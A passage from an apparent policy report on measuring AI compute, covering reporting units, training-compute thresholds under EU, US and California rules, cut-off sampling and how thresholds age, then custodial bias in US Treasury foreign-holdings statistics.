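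Cloud providers already record chip-hours to bill customers, but deciding which hours count is difficult because customers often pay for chips they don't use. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. If the customer in the example left a quarter of its 10,000 chips idle, a provider could accurately report 21.6 million chip-hours from its invoices or 16.2 million from its scheduling software.

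A running chip may also perform far fewer operations than it could. The cost estimates in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assume utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and at most 20% for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Two customers with equal chip-hours could therefore perform very different numbers of operations. This matters less for a national total, because a chip running at 10% of its peak is as unavailable to other users as one running at 60%.

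Electricity use is attractive to report because operators already have meters. But a site's meter does not separate AI chips from ordinary servers, or one customer from another. Power figures are also easy to misread. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025 most likely covers only computing equipment. If it also covered cooling and other overheads, the computing equipment would account for about 1.1 to 1.7 gigawatts. Chips also differ in efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that a megawatt of Trainium2 chips supplies about 23% less compute than a megawatt of the other chips that Anthropic rents. Electricity figures are more useful for checking other reports, and analysts sometimes use them to infer chip numbers where no better source exists.

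### How honest reports can differ

Suppose the customer with 10,000 H100s uses them to develop a model and then has to report the model's training compute. The total depends on what the customer counts. This table assumes 16-bit precision in every row except the top one, an achieved utilisation of 40%, and a final training run that took 10% of the chip-hours. It also assumes that fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and generating synthetic data (training data that a model produces) took another 20%.

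| What the customer counts | Operations reported |
|---|---|
| All 90 days at peak 8-bit speed | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| All 90 days at peak 16-bit speed | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| All 90 days at achieved speed | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Achieved speed, with a quarter of the chips idle | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Final run, fine-tuning and synthetic data | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| Final run only | 3.1 × 10^24 |

The largest figure is 50 times the smallest. It exceeds the 10^26 threshold in the 2024 US proposal, while the two smallest fall below the EU's 10^25 threshold.

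The European Commission's non-binding guidelines settle most of these choices for the EU. Developers report the operations their chips actually performed, so the hardware formula multiplies peak speed by utilisation, and idle chips add nothing. All operations count equally, whatever their precision. *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends the same on the grounds that the total number of operations is the main driver of capabilities. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore report up to twice as many operations from the same chips in the same time, although the chips' total processing performance (TPP) would not change.

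To determine whether a model crosses the 10^25 threshold, a developer must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning before release and the training of any existing models that the developer combined to build the new one. Compute used to generate synthetic data also counts, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

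Developers may leave out tests of the model and experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something, so an abandoned training run seems not to count if nothing from it went into the final model. In distillation, where a model is trained on a stronger model's outputs, they may also leave out the training of the stronger "parent" model. A distilled model can therefore have a low reported figure even if much of its ability comes from a very large training run.

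Erben and colleagues would have excluded the compute used to generate most synthetic data. They argue that developers can reuse the data for other models, like any other dataset, and that the compute behind each sample depends on how many samples the developer discards. The Commission's rule is closer to the AI Act, whose preamble lists synthetic data generation as part of training. The rule is also harder to comply with, because developers must keep records of work whose results they discarded.

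The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes to be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and expects developers to document their assumptions. A developer could therefore report 9.2 × 10^24 operations without breaking the guidelines even if the true figure were 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The margin is narrower than the typical gap between the two estimation methods. If a developer reported the lower estimate and the true figure was 1.4 times higher, the error would be outside the margin. A 30% error is still small compared with the fiftyfold range in the table, so a precise definition matters more for data quality than precise measurement.

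### What a training-run figure misses

Training operations were a better guide to a developer's total compute when pre-training took nearly all of a model's training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B in 2024 took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. Reasoning models work through a problem in a long intermediate text before they answer. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, used about 20% of its training compute after pre-training.

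The EU's definition includes reinforcement learning before release, but the compute is easy to undercount because much of it goes into generating the model's attempts at a task. Erben and colleagues give the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on that move took about 10^11. A developer who counted only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. The hardware method would capture all of it, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation.

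The EU's threshold does not count the compute a model uses after release, which can substitute for training in reasoning models. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that generates many answers or reasons at length. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. If the argument is right, a model well below the EU threshold could match one far above it, with the extra compute spread over millions of user requests. *Beyond Training* still considers thresholds on training compute useful for a first screening of models.

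Company accounts suggest that final training runs are a small part of developers' spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimate that they made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3% over roughly the following year. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These estimates have wide margins of error. Final runs also keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of computing operations is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending.

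Those percentages leave out the cost of serving users. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. The rest went to free access for users. If final runs took the same share of research compute at Anthropic as at the three other companies, they would account for about 6–15% of its total compute spending. This estimate is rough because Anthropic runs all its work on one shared pool of chips and does not disclose how it divides the cost.

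The share for paying customers had been up to 44% a year earlier, so serving users is not coming to dominate Anthropic's compute use. The amount spent on serving them still more than doubled, and Anthropic says customer demand exceeds its compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

Much of the world's AI compute also belongs to firms that would never file a report on a large training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts OpenAI's share of the world total at around 10–15% at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

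For a national total, then, officials would do better to ask owners for their installed chips and cloud providers for chip-hours, with reserved and running hours in separate columns. Operations per training run are still the right figure for alerts about the largest models. In either case, the form should ask for the inputs as well as the result: the chip model, the number of chips, the hours and, for training runs, the precision and utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend that EU notices include much of this. Officials could then apply the same conversion to every report, and recalculate the figures when a better unit than TPP is available. Respondents would have to reveal more, since a competitor could learn more from a list of chip models and hours than from a single total.

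## Setting the threshold

If everyone who owned an AI chip had to report, the requirement would cover universities, small start-ups and hobbyists with one machine. Statistical agencies face the same problem with factories and shops, and many use cut-off sampling, in which they collect data from firms above a certain size and estimate or ignore the rest. The US Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Energy Information Administration all do this, according to Yorgason, Lent and colleagues in *Cut‐Off Sampling in Federal Establishment Surveys*.

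### How cut-off sampling works

Cut-off sampling suits populations in which a few members hold most of the total. *A Framework for Cut-off Sampling in Business Survey Design* (Benedetti, Bee and Espa, 2010) divides firms into three groups. The agency surveys every firm in the "take-all" group, a random sample of the "take-some" group and none in the "take-nothing" group. For compute, that could mean quarterly reports from every holder of more than 10,000 chips, a sample of those with 500 to 10,000, and nothing from smaller holders. In its monthly survey of manufacturing, Statistics Canada leaves out the smallest factories, which together account for 2% of each province's shipments.

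The agency can estimate the missing part from a ratio, d, which is the excluded firms' total divided by the covered firms' total:

estimated total = covered total × (1 + d)

The true d is unknown, so the agency usually estimates it from an earlier, fuller survey. The resulting error in the total is the assumed d minus the true d, multiplied by the covered total. If the covered firms hold 1 million chips and officials assume that d is 0.10 when it is 0.25, they will estimate 1.1 million chips instead of 1.25 million, which is 12% too low even if every report is accurate.

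Elisson and Elvers (2001), in *Cut-off Sampling and Estimation*, point out that an agency that leaves small firms out of a total without estimating their contribution is also making an assumption, namely that they contribute almost nothing. If it publishes a growth rate, it is assuming that small firms grow as fast as large ones. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners of AI compute have been gaining share, which means the smaller owners have grown more slowly. Surveying only those five and scaling up their figures by the early-2024 ratio of total compute to theirs would have put the total for the end of 2025 about 13% too high.

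Elisson and Elvers, who worked at Statistics Sweden, also tested how well an agency can estimate the part of a total that falls below its cutoff. They used tax records to estimate the turnover of firms with 10 to 19 employees from that of firms with 20 to 49, assuming the same turnover per employee within an industry. In four of the five industries they show, which were chosen to give a range of results, the estimate for the small firms was within about 8% of the truth. For leather, it was 45% too low. But the error in the total for all leather firms with at least 10 employees was only 9%, because larger firms accounted for most of the turnover. An estimate of small holders' compute could be equally poor without distorting a national total much, as long as small holders own little of the compute.

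Cut-off sampling also has practical advantages. Benedetti and colleagues note that an up-to-date register of small firms is expensive to keep, and that small firms respond less often. *Cut-off Sampling and Total Survey Error*, a letter responding to their article, argues that cut-off sampling is often the most accurate method for very uneven populations if the agency estimates the excluded part.

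### The share of firms and the share of compute

A threshold can exempt nearly every firm and still cover most of the compute, or exempt nearly every firm and miss most of it. A Pareto distribution, which statisticians often use for quantities such as wealth and city size, illustrates the difference. Let m be the smallest holding, T the threshold, and a the tail index, a number that is higher when large holdings are rarer. Then:

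share of firms above T = (T/m)^(−a)

share of compute above T = (T/m)^(1−a)

The exponents differ because the second formula weights each firm by its size. The number of firms with a holding of size x is proportional to x^(−a−1), so the compute they hold is proportional to x^(−a). Adding this up from T upwards gives T^(1−a)/(a−1), and adding it up from m gives m^(1−a)/(a−1). Dividing the first by the second gives the formula. The formula holds only if a is above 1, since otherwise the total is infinite.

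This table assumes a smallest holding of 100 chips.

| Threshold (chips) | Firms reporting, a = 1.05 | Compute covered, a = 1.05 | Firms reporting, a = 1.2 | Compute covered, a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.9% | 89% | 6.3% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 79% | 0.4% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 0.07% | 71% | 0.03% | 25% |

At a threshold of 10,000 chips, fewer than 1% of firms report whether a is 1.05 or 1.2, but coverage is 79% in the first case and 40% in the second. If officials assumed a was 1.05 when it was really 1.2, their estimate of the total would be half the true figure. The opposite mistake would make their estimate twice the true figure.

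Officials can also choose the share of compute they want to cover and work out the threshold from that. To cover 80% of compute, they could set the threshold at about 8,700 chips if a is 1.05, and fewer than 1% of firms would have to report. If a is 1.2, the threshold would need to be about 305 chips, and 26% of firms would have to report.

The formula probably overstates coverage because it puts no limit on the largest holding. With a at 1.05, it places 56% of all compute in holdings of more than 10 million chips. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply that the whole world had only about 12 to 17 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The five largest owners together held 8 to 12 million of them, so it is very unlikely that any one company held 10 million. If the largest holding in a country is 1 million chips, the share above T becomes:

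(T^(1−a) − M^(1−a)) / (m^(1−a) − M^(1−a))

where M is the largest holding. Coverage at 10,000 chips then falls from 79% to 44% if a is 1.05, and from 40% to 28% if a is 1.2. Both figures are too low to ignore the firms below the line.

### What would settle the real value

Nobody has published the data needed to estimate a for AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives estimates for the largest companies, but it puts a "significant minority" of the world's chips into an "Other" category with no breakdown and combines all Chinese customers into one group. Nvidia's disclosures cover only the top of the distribution. According to Epoch AI's description of its methods, five customers made up a little over 50% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, and the other customers led that quarter's growth. The estimate of a depends on how many firms account for the remaining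 revenue.

Other measures of concentration are not a good substitute. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calculates a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of the squares of all companies' shares) of 0.054 for 740 companies in AI compute and hardware. Those are shares of business ties between companies, not of chips. If five companies own 71% of the world's compute, the index for ownership must be at least 0.10.

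Data centre sizes also give reason not to assume a Pareto distribution. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, found that a lognormal distribution fits the capacities of operating and planned campuses in Texas well, once they had removed one extremely large project. A lognormal distribution also has a few very large members, but far fewer small ones than a Pareto distribution. The fitted distribution has a mean of 225 megawatts and a standard deviation of 1,540 megawatts, which implies that campuses above 100 megawatts make up about 28% of all campuses and have about 92% of the capacity. These figures don't carry over directly to compute, because some of the campuses are only planned and a campus is not the same as a holder, but they suggest that a high threshold could miss less than the Pareto formula implies.

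Officials could try to estimate a from the reports they receive, since the number of firms above a given size should fall in a regular way as the size rises. The standard error of the estimate is roughly a divided by the square root of the number of firms. With 50 firms and an a of 1.2, that is 0.17, which is more than the difference between 1.05 and 1.2. Distinguishing the two values reliably would take about 250 firms, and most countries probably have fewer than that above 10,000 chips. The estimate would also not show whether firms below the threshold follow the same pattern.

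A better source would be a list of one country's chip holders and their chip counts, including holders well below the proposed threshold. Officials could compile it from chip sellers' estimates of their end customers and a one-off survey of smaller holders. They could then calculate the coverage of any threshold without assuming a distribution.

### What the threshold applies to

A threshold of 10,000 chips means little until officials decide which chips to count together. For example, a corporate group might own 24,000 H100s through three subsidiaries with 8,000 each, keep them at four sites with 6,000 each, and rent 12,000 of them to one customer under two equal contracts. The chips would exceed the threshold if officials counted them by group or by customer, but not by subsidiary, site or contract.

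| Threshold of 10,000 chips per | Largest unit | Report required? |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate group | 24,000 | Yes, on all 24,000 |
| Subsidiary | 8,000 | No |
| Site | 6,000 | No |
| Customer | 12,000 | Yes, on that customer |
| Contract | 6,000 | No |

A per-model threshold is based on the number of operations used in training rather than the number of chips. If the customer spent 30 days training one model on its 12,000 chips at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the training would use about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is enough to require a notice under the EU AI Act but far below the 10^26 threshold in California's law.

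For a national total, the corporate group is the best unit, because moving chips between subsidiaries or sites does not change the group's holdings, but officials need to know which companies belong to each group. Elisson and Elvers found Swedish firms that had no registered employees but as much turnover as a firm with 50 or even 500, partly because groups reported their sales and their staff through different legal units. A compute register could contain similar errors if one subsidiary bought the chips and another ran them.

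Joint ownership complicates grouping further. Epoch AI notes that outside investors or developers co-own some of xAI's data centres and will co-own Hyperion, a very large site that Meta is building. If a rule assigned each venture to its majority owner, three equal partners could all leave their venture out of their reports. The simplest solution is to make such a venture file its own report.

Site thresholds make sense when officials want to compare reports with electricity use, but they miss a firm with many small sites. The November 2026 US rule partly avoids this problem by counting linked data centres together. Customer thresholds are necessary for finding large users. Contract thresholds are the weakest, because the parties can split a rental into as many contracts as they like.

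Per-model thresholds also need a rule on what counts as one model. California's rule covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-R1 and the model it came from, DeepSeek-V3, as one model. Even with a clear rule, a developer could train ten separate models with 9 × 10^25 operations each, and none would reach a threshold of 10^26.

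Lawmakers sometimes add a revenue test to protect small companies. In 2025, a committee of the California State Assembly added a minimum of $100 million in annual revenue to the definition of a "large developer" in an AI bill, to avoid overburdening start-ups. The state's frontier-AI law has a similar test for its stricter duties. A revenue test is reasonable for safety obligations, which cost money to meet, but it would make a compute statistic incomplete by excluding, for example, a new company with 50,000 rented chips and no sales.

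Officials also have to decide whether to apply the threshold to chips held on a single date or over a period. If a customer rents 40,000 chips for three weeks in the middle of a quarter, it holds none on the last day and averages about 9,200 over the quarter, still below a threshold of 10,000. Only a threshold based on the highest number held during the quarter would require a report. The report should still give the quantity on a fixed date so that officials can calculate a total, since adding up every firm's peak would count chips twice when they moved from one customer to another.

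### How holdings slip under the threshold

Many customes use several cloud providers for ordinary business reasons. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main providers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. If a customer rents 7,500 chips from each of four clouds, it has 30,000, but no provider would have to report it under a threshold of 10,000 chips per customer. A threshold of 2,000 would require all four to report, and officials could add up the reports if every provider identified the customer by the same ID number. Alternatively, the customer could file, since it knows its own total.

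Splitting contracts is easier to prevent because one provider can see all its contracts with the same customer. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and must add together the transactions they know one person made in a day. Deliberately splitting a transaction to avoid the report is a crime. A similar rule for compute would need to cover affiliates, because a customer could sign each contract through a different subsidiary.

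Developers also have legitimate reasons to divide a training run between sites. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) project that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts of power by June 2030 if recent trends continued, more than any existing industrial site uses. They expect companies to respond by spreading training over several locations. Under the 2024 US proposal, two sites with 40,000 H100s each, joined by a connection too slow for them to count as one cluster, would each have been below the threshold at 8-bit precision, although together they would have exceeded it.

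Firms may also deliberately stay just below a threshold, which economists call bunching. In *Beyond FLOPs*, the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn suggest that developers could stop training at a legal limit to avoid regulation, leaving their models more error-prone. They present this as a possibility and do not cite a case.

Measuring bunching requires data from both sides of the threshold. Researchers count the firms in narrow size bands, fit a smooth curve to the bands further away, and check whether there are more firms just below the threshold and fewer just above it than the curve predicts. Epoch AI's public list doesn't allow this test for AI models. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI had identified above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, six have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so developers were not obviously avoiding that range. But the EU's duties did not apply until August 2025,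 and Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models were above the threshold. When it has to estimate training compute from benchmark scores, its figures are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

A reporting scheme that collects nothing from firms below its threshold cannot detect whether firms are bunching just under it. The European Commission is better placed than most authorities because it can ask for the training compute of smaller general-purpose models. Elsewhere, data from a small random sample of firms below the threshold would be enough.

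Firms can also end up on the wrong side of a threshold because a register is out of date. Elisson and Elvers describe an earlier Swedish study of an investment survey that excluded firms with fewer than 20 employees. The survey's outdated register of firms caused serious errors near the threshold. AI companies can grow much faster than Swedish manufacturers, so a register of compute holders would go out of date sooner.

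The incentive to stay below a threshold depends on what happens above it. The paperwork under the 2024 US proposal would have been trivial for a company with 50,000 H100s. Companies are more likely to stay just below the limit under the November 2026 rule, where a data centre that goes above the limit for Chinese customers needs a licence. A government that wants good statistics should therefore avoid attaching other obligations to the statistical threshold.

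### How a fixed threshold ages

A threshold set at the size of today's largest system will soon cover systems much smaller than the leading one. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year between 2019 and early 2025. At that rate, a fixed threshold falls to 40% of the leading system's performance after one year, 16% after two and about 1% after five. In 2024, the US proposed a threshold of 10^20 operations a second. By March 2025, the leading system, xAI's Colossus, was already twice as fast as that, measured at 16-bit precision. By November 2026, the largest known data centre, Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. That is about 3 × 10^21 operations a second at 8-bit precision, or 30 times the proposed threshold.

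As chips become faster, a threshold set as a number of chips exempts more and more compute, while fewer and fewer chips are enough to reach a threshold set in TPP. Reaching the limit in the November 2026 rule takes fewer than half as many B200s as H100s, and it will take even fewer future chips. TPP is the safer choice for a national total, because coverage grows as chips improve and officials can raise the threshold when the paperwork becomes excessive.

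Training thresholds become outdated even faster. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, so the largest training runs go from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 17 months. It counted 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and 33 by mid-2025. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model it estimated to be above 10^26. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 summary, the largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

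Two sets of forecasts from spring 2025 suggest how many models will qualify:

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central forecast | Range or upper figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | Up to 306 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | Up to 148 |

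Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a range between a conservative and an aggressive scenario, while *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median and a 95th percentile. The two forecasts are roughly consistent. If the number of models grew steadily between Epoch AI's two central figures, about 118 would exceed 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2029, which is between the other forecast's median and 95th percentile.

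Regulators will probably face higher numbers than these. Epoch AI counts only "notable" models, such as those that many researchers cite or that matched the state of the art, and it excludes later versions built on the same training run. In 2025 it knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 operations, and only 156 of them were notable. The gap between all models and notable ones should widen for any threshold that falls far behind the frontier.

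One solution is a threshold that moves with the frontier. Pilz and colleagues included a system in their dataset if, when it began operating, it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system. Epoch AI forecasts that only 11 notable models released in 2030 will have used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, compared with a total of 235 models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 by then. But a moving threshold requires regulators to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may not disclose. It would also make a poor basis for a statistical series, because a firm whose holdings stayed the same would eventually fall below the threshold and stop reporting.

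Officials could instead fix the share of compute they are willing to miss, as Statistics Canada does with its bottom 2%. They would then recalculate the threshold after each benchmark survey and publish figures under both the old and new thresholds, so that users could tell a change in compute from a change in coverage. The threshold might have to be low. In the Pareto example, missing only 2% would mean a threshold of 150 chips if a is 1.05 and 111 if a is 1.2, so most firms would have to report. Excluding more compute and estimating it would be much cheaper.

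Existing laws differ in how officials can revise their thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission can change the EU's 10^25 threshold, or add others, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number of users. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, New York's legislature has already amended its law, bringing it into line with California's through changes signed in March 2026.

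### Whether compute thresholds pick out the models that matter

Critics doubt that even up-to-date compute thresholds work. Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the threshold of 10^26 operations in the 2023 US executive order arbitrary and argues that developers can train capable models with limited compute.

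Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn give examples of such efficiency gains. Google DeepMind's experimental model Griffin performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. There are also examples of extra compute producing little benefit. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

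Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a more limited use of thresholds, as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on their work to compare possible positions for a threshold. A threshold above the frontier would catch models with new capabilities that are hard to predict, but models at the frontier may already be dangerous. A threshold below the frontier is the most cautious but may burden developers unnecessarily. Pistillo and colleagues, who take a similar view, add that a threshold needs a mechanism for updates.

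Epoch AI's attempt to estimate training compute from benchmark scores offers some evidence that compute tracks capability, since the method would fail if the two were only weakly related. In tests on models whose compute was known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. Training compute varies by many orders of magnitude, so this is a fairly strong relationship, but it is too loose to place individual models accurately. For example, the method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch AI restricted the comparison to relatively efficient language models and left out reasoning models.

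The critics are probably right that a threshold alone will misclassify some models, and this will become more common as developers rely less on pre-training. Heim and Koessler's case for using a threshold as a filter still holds, because a filter only has to reduce the number of models that officials examine. But nobody would examine a dangerous model below the threshold unless regulators could also select models on other grounds, as the European Commission can.

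These objections matter much less for statistics. A risk filter fails if it misses one dangerous model, however small, but leaving out a firm with 200 chips hardly changes a national total. Efficiency gains don't matter either, because a chip counts the same however capable the model it trains. A statistical threshold works as long as the compute it leaves out is small or officials can estimate it. A threshold in TPP also applies directly to the quantity officials want to measure, an advantage over the Swedish survey, which used the number of employees as a rough guide to turnover.

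Firms above a threshold may still not disclose their capacity voluntarily. Pilz and colleagues searched public sources for every AI supercomputer above their 1% threshold and estimated that they had found only 10–20% of total capacity. Most of what they missed was above the threshold, but its owners had not disclosed it. This is the strongest reason to make reporting compulsory.

A government that wants both statistics and alerts should set separate thresholds. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a precedent in the US Treasury's rules on American investment in Chinese AI companies. Investors must notify the Treasury of certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^23 operations, and the rules prohibit certain deals above 10^25, or above 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological data. For compute reporting, a low threshold for each corporate group's holdings would supply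 data for the national total, and a much higher threshold for each customer's use would trigger alerts.

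## How reporting by custodians distorts statistics on foreign investment

Owners know best what they own, but a government can't compel owners who live abroad to report it. The US Treasury faces this problem when it measures foreign investment, so it makes intermediaries report instead. The Treasury International Capital (TIC) system, which the Federal Reserve operates with the Treasury, tracks the American shares and bonds that foreigners own and the foreign ones that Americans own. According to the US Treasury's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities* (2026), foreigners held $35.3 trillion of US securities at the end of June 2025, including $9.1 trillion of Treasuries, the debt of the federal government.

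### Who files, and why custodians

Banks and other financial firms report deposits, loans and short-term securities on the TIC system's B forms, other companies report on the C forms, and a quarterly D form covers derivatives. The most important form for shares and bonds is the monthly SLT, which covers long-term securities (shares, and debt with an original term of more than a year). Respondents give the market value of holdings, purchases, sales and changes in value for each country and type of security. The annual and benchmark surveys collect holdings security by security.

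US-resident custodians, issuers of securities and end-investors file the Treasury's Form SLT, according to its *Supporting Statement, SLT(1505-0235)(May 2021)* (2021). A custodian is a bank or similar firm that keeps securities for other people. Filing is compulsory under the Treasury's *Instructions for the Monthly Treasury International Capital (TIC) Form SLT* (2021). The reporting threshold is $1 billion, which a 2022 revision of the form left unchanged, according to Dechert's *U.S. Treasury Implements Significant Changes to TIC SLT Form* (2022). A firm adds up its reportable holdings and issues across the whole group, at market value on the last business day of the month, according to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *New Treasury Department Reporting Obligations*. A firm with $600 million of Japanese shares and $500 million of German bonds would therefore have to file.

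The system relies on custodians because the Treasury cannot require a pension fund in Seoul to report, but it can require the New York bank that holds the fund's bonds to do so. Custody is also concentrated. In the 2025 survey of foreign holdings, only 210 custodians and end-investors had to report, and the ten largest custodians accounted for 85% of the value. The Treasury publishes the SLT figures only about six weeks after the month ends.

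### One bond and three countries

Suppose a Chinese insurance company buys $100 million of Treasury bonds through a bank in Brussels. The Brussels bank places the order with a London broker and then keeps the bonds in its own account at a custodian in New York.

| Party | What it knows about the owner | What it reports to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese insurer | It owns the bonds | Nothing |
| Brussels bank | Its client is the insurer | Nothing |
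| New York custodian | Its client is a Brussels bank | $100 million held in Belgium |

US statistics therefore show $100 million more in Belgium and no change in China, even though everyone followed the rules. *Understanding U.S. Cross-Border Securities Data* (Bertaut, Griever and Tryon, 2006) describes the same chain with an Italian investor and a Swiss bank. It calls the result custodial bias, because it assigns too much to countries with large custody businesses.

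The custodian reports the country of the last foreign intermediary before New York, however many there are in the chain. If the insurer used a Hong Kong bank that in turn used the Brussels bank, the custodian would still report Belgium. The custodian could also mistake a foreign government for a private investor. If the buyer were China's central bank, the bonds might appear as private Belgian holdings. The Treasury acknowledges that some holdings it attributes to private intermediaries in custody centres may belong to foreign governments.

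The insurer could later open its own account in New York and move the bonds there. Belgium's recorded holdings would then fall by $100 million and China's would rise by the same amount, although nobody had bought or sold anything. The SLT allows for such moves because changes in holdings don't have to equal net purchases plus price changes. Federal Reserve staff review the difference and ask respondents about large gaps.

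American companies issue many bonds abroad, and these usually settle through two international depositories, Euroclear in Belgium and Clearstream in Luxembourg. US respondents typically know only the depository's country, so they report that as the holder's country.

### The recorded swings

These are the Treasuries that the US recorded for several countries at the end of June, in billions of dollars. The figures for Luxembourg cover only long-term Treasuries.

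| Holder | 2013 | 2014 | 2017 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 176 | 363 | 98 | 227 | 429 |
| Luxembourg | 107 | 111 | 174 | 200 | 308 |
| United Kingdom | 152 | 160 | 234 | 530 | 853 |
| Cayman Islands | 152 | 171 | 249 | 261 | 440 |
| Mainland China | 1,277 | 1,269 | 1,146 | 1,061 | 731 |
| All foreign holders | 5,595 | 6,015 | 6,145 | 7,502 | 9,076 |

Belgium is the clearest case. Its recorded holdings doubled in the year to June 2014, accounting for 45% of the worldwide increase. They then fell by almost three quarters in three years, while the world total rose slightly. Belgian savers and banks are very unlikely to have traded on that scale. One or more large owners probably moved bonds into Belgian custody and later moved them out or sold them, but the TIC data can't identify those owners.

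Luxembourg's figure has risen more smoothly, but it is just as hard to explain by the wealth of its residents. Wolf Street's *Largest “Foreign” Holders of US Treasuries* (2026) puts it at $436 billion in May 2026, including short-term Treasuries, which is more than $600,000 per inhabitant. Custody is only part of the reason, because Luxembourg, Ireland and the Cayman Islands also host many investment funds whose investors live elsewhere. A Luxembourg fund is the legal owner of its bonds and a resident of Luxembourg, so the figure is correct by the TIC system's definition even if every investor in the fund is German.

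The British increase is harder to judge because London has custodians, fund managers and banks that trade for themselves, and the TIC data do not separate them. The British total in the data reached a record $949 billion in May 2026.

These problems also make the decline in China's holdings of US Treasuries hard to interpret. Its recorded holdings fell by $546 billion between 2013 and 2025, and by June 2026 they were down to $633 billion, according to the Cayman Independent's *Cayman remains sixth-largest US Treasury holder despite fall* (2026). If Chinese investors moved some of their bonds to European custodians, they sold less than the recorded decline. The rise in Belgium's recorded holdings since 2017 is consistent with such a move but doesn't prove it, since investors from any country can use a Belgian custodian.

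The US Treasury warns in its *Preliminary Report on Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities at End-June 2025* (2026) that its custodial data "cannot attribute holdings of U.S. securities with complete accuracy". It adds that bonds held in custody in a third country will not appear under their true owner, and neither will bonds that foreign portfolio managers hold for clients elsewhere. The Treasury therefore considers it difficult to draw precise conclusions about changes in individual countries' holdings.

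### Correcting the country of the trade

Until early 2023, the Treasury collected data on purchases and sales on a separate form, Form S, mostly from brokers. A broker reported the country of the first foreign party it dealt with. In the example, the American seller's broker would have reported a sale to the United Kingdom, because the order came from London. The statistics would have shown a British purchase and a Belgian holding of the same bonds, and no change for China.

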